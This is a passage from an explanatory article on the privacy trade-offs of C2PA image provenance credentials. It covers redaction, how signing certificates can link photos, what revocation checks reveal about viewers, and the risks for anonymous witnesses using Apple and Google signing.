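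Governments could put more pressure on people to reveal their identity. In an analysis of possible harms, which the World Privacy Forum quotes, C2PA considers states that issue digital certificates to all citizens or require journalists to attach their identity to what they post. It warns that such certificates could help a government suppress speech or persecute journalists. C2PA advises that tools get clear consent before collecting data, but it cannot force a toolmaker or a government to follow this guidance.

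### Redaction

A photographer can remove some of the information from a picture after signing it, a process C2PA calls redaction. Suppose a camera's manifest has one metadata assertion with the camera model and the GPS position. Editing software can delete that assertion and add an update manifest with a new assertion that contains only the model.

C2PA doesn't allow the list of actions to be removed because it considers the list essential to the file's history. The required record of a removal usually shows what kind of information is missing, so a reader who learns that the photographer deleted a location can at least guess that the location was sensitive.

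Redaction changes only the photographer's copy. C2PA acknowledges in its analysis of harms that redacted information may still be accessible, for instance to someone who saved the original file. Some services also remove information less selectively than the standard allows. The World Privacy Forum describes a delivery network that discards the entire credential when a customer turns off the setting that preserves it. This hides the location but also removes the evidence that the picture came from a camera.

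### Certificates that link pictures

A manifest with no name or location can still connect someone's pictures. Suppose a camera signs every picture with the same certificate, and its owner posts holiday photos under their own name and a protest photo anonymously, all of them signed. Anyone can see that the certificates are identical. The match needs only one other picture and, unlike a sensor noise score, leaves no doubt that the same certificate signed both.

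Makers can avoid this by changing how many pictures each certificate covers, which also changes what happens when they revoke one.

| Each certificate covers | Who can link pictures by certificate | Effect of revoking it |
|---|---|---|
| A whole model | Nobody, beyond the model | Honest owners' pictures fail too |
| One device | Anyone with two of its pictures | All pictures from that device fail |
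| One picture | Only someone with the issuing records | One picture fails |

Google chose a separate certificate for each picture. According to its September 2025 description of signing on the Pixel 10, the phone uses each key only once. The certificate authority checks that the request comes from a genuine device and does not log details, such as internet addresses, that could identify the user. People outside Google have to trust it to follow this policy. If Google keeps no record linking the certificates, it may be unable to find and revoke those for every picture from a phone that turns out to be compromised.

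Apple puts the same signature on every reference image and keeps the link between each image and its sensor in a private revocation record. According to the privacy passage that Schneier quotes, the service that holds this record never receives the picture. But a government that obtained both this record and the factory record of which sensor belongs to which phone might be able to trace an anonymous image to a particular iPhone, and then use sales or account records to find its owner.

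The protection also depends on which file the photographer shares. One of Schneier's commenters quotes a warning from Apple that a Reference mode photo may include the phone's serial number if the owner shares it before developing it. This complicates the advice to keep the digital negative in case of a dispute, because showing it to a court or newspaper could identify the phone.

Neither Google's one-time keys nor Apple's shared signature removes sensor noise from the picture. Apple's servers do only the processing that makes a reference image viewable, and pictures with little processing tend to be easier to match to their sensor. Unless Apple suppresses this noise, someone with several reference images from one phone might be able to link them, although Apple says outsiders cannot. There seems to be no published test of this.

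### What a revocation check reveals about viewers

Checking a picture's credentials can also reveal information about the viewer. When a checking tool asks a certificate authority online whether it has revoked a certificate, the authority learns the certificate's number, the time and the internet address of the request. C2PA made this query optional for that reason, which weakens security as described earlier.

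How much the query reveals depends on how many pictures share the certificate. If a million copies of an editing program use the same one, the authority learns only that someone is checking a picture from that program, but if each picture has its own, the certificate's number identifies the exact picture. One-time certificates therefore protect the photographer but can make an online check reveal more about the viewer. A government that controlled the authority could use the queries to find out who was looking at a banned photograph.

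A downloaded list of revoked certificates keeps private which certificate a user is checking, because the tool fetches every revoked number and searches for the certificate's number on the user's own device. Apple uses such lists for reference images, and Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to allow them. The main drawback is size. If an authority had revoked ten million one-time certificates and each number took 16 bytes, the list would be 160 megabytes, and tools would have to keep it up to date.

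Signing software can store a record of the signing certificate's status in the manifest. Reading that record reveals nothing about the viewer, but it does not show whether the certificate was revoked later.

### Witnesses who cannot give their names

Someone who photographs a crime by their own government needs strangers to believe the picture and needs to hide their identity from officials. Apple's design comes closest to meeting both needs, and Gregory notes that it does not rely on location data.

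Even so, a reference image can narrow the search. Suppose one shows a burning police station, and Apple's timestamps place it between 14:00 and 14:10. Only two iPhone models can make such an image. If the phone network's records show 12 of those phones near the building then, the photographer is probably one of 12 people, and finding this out doesn't require breaking Apple's cryptography. An unsigned picture of the same scene could have come from any phone in the crowd. Keeping the phone offline for a day would widen the time window, which would hide the photographer better but date the image less precisely.

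Many witnesses would probably be safer giving the original file to a newspaper, whose staff can check the manifest, remove the location and thumbnail, blur faces and publish the result under the newspaper's identity. Kaptur reports that a framework from Canadian and Norwegian media organisations recommends signing at publication, and that IPTC now keeps a list of certificates that belong to real news organisations. Readers then rely on the newspaper instead of an unknown photographer, but the witness has to trust the newspaper to protect its files and resist demands to name its sources.

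People without signing devices face the opposite problem of having no credential at all. One camera maker in the World Privacy Forum's study planned to offer signing only to selected media outlets, through a separate licence. Besides the gaps in China and the European Union, according to 杨 (2026), in *苹果首次公开iPhone图像防伪技术，给照片加上“身份证”*, Apple's Reference mode does not work on the folding iPhone Duo, which Apple launched alongside the 18 Pro.

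Lacking a credential may do the most harm to people and outlets that few readers know. Kaptur describes a Norwegian study of about 2,000 news consumers in three countries, in which provenance information increased trust in both the picture and its source. The gains were largest for the outlets that people trusted least at the start. A small exile website that ignores credentials therefore gives up much more potential trust than an established newspaper does. An electoral researcher who tested C2PA on an observation mission told the forum that warnings about "unknown" origins would confuse people and cause distrust.

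Sensor noise gives people with ordinary phones another way to support a picture's authenticity. A photographer can show the phone to a newspaper or human rights group, where an examiner can privately compare its noise pattern with the disputed picture. Cheap phones have this pattern too, but the examiner would first have to rule out false matches with other phones of the same model. The photographer would have to reveal their identity to the organisation and either travel there or send the phone.
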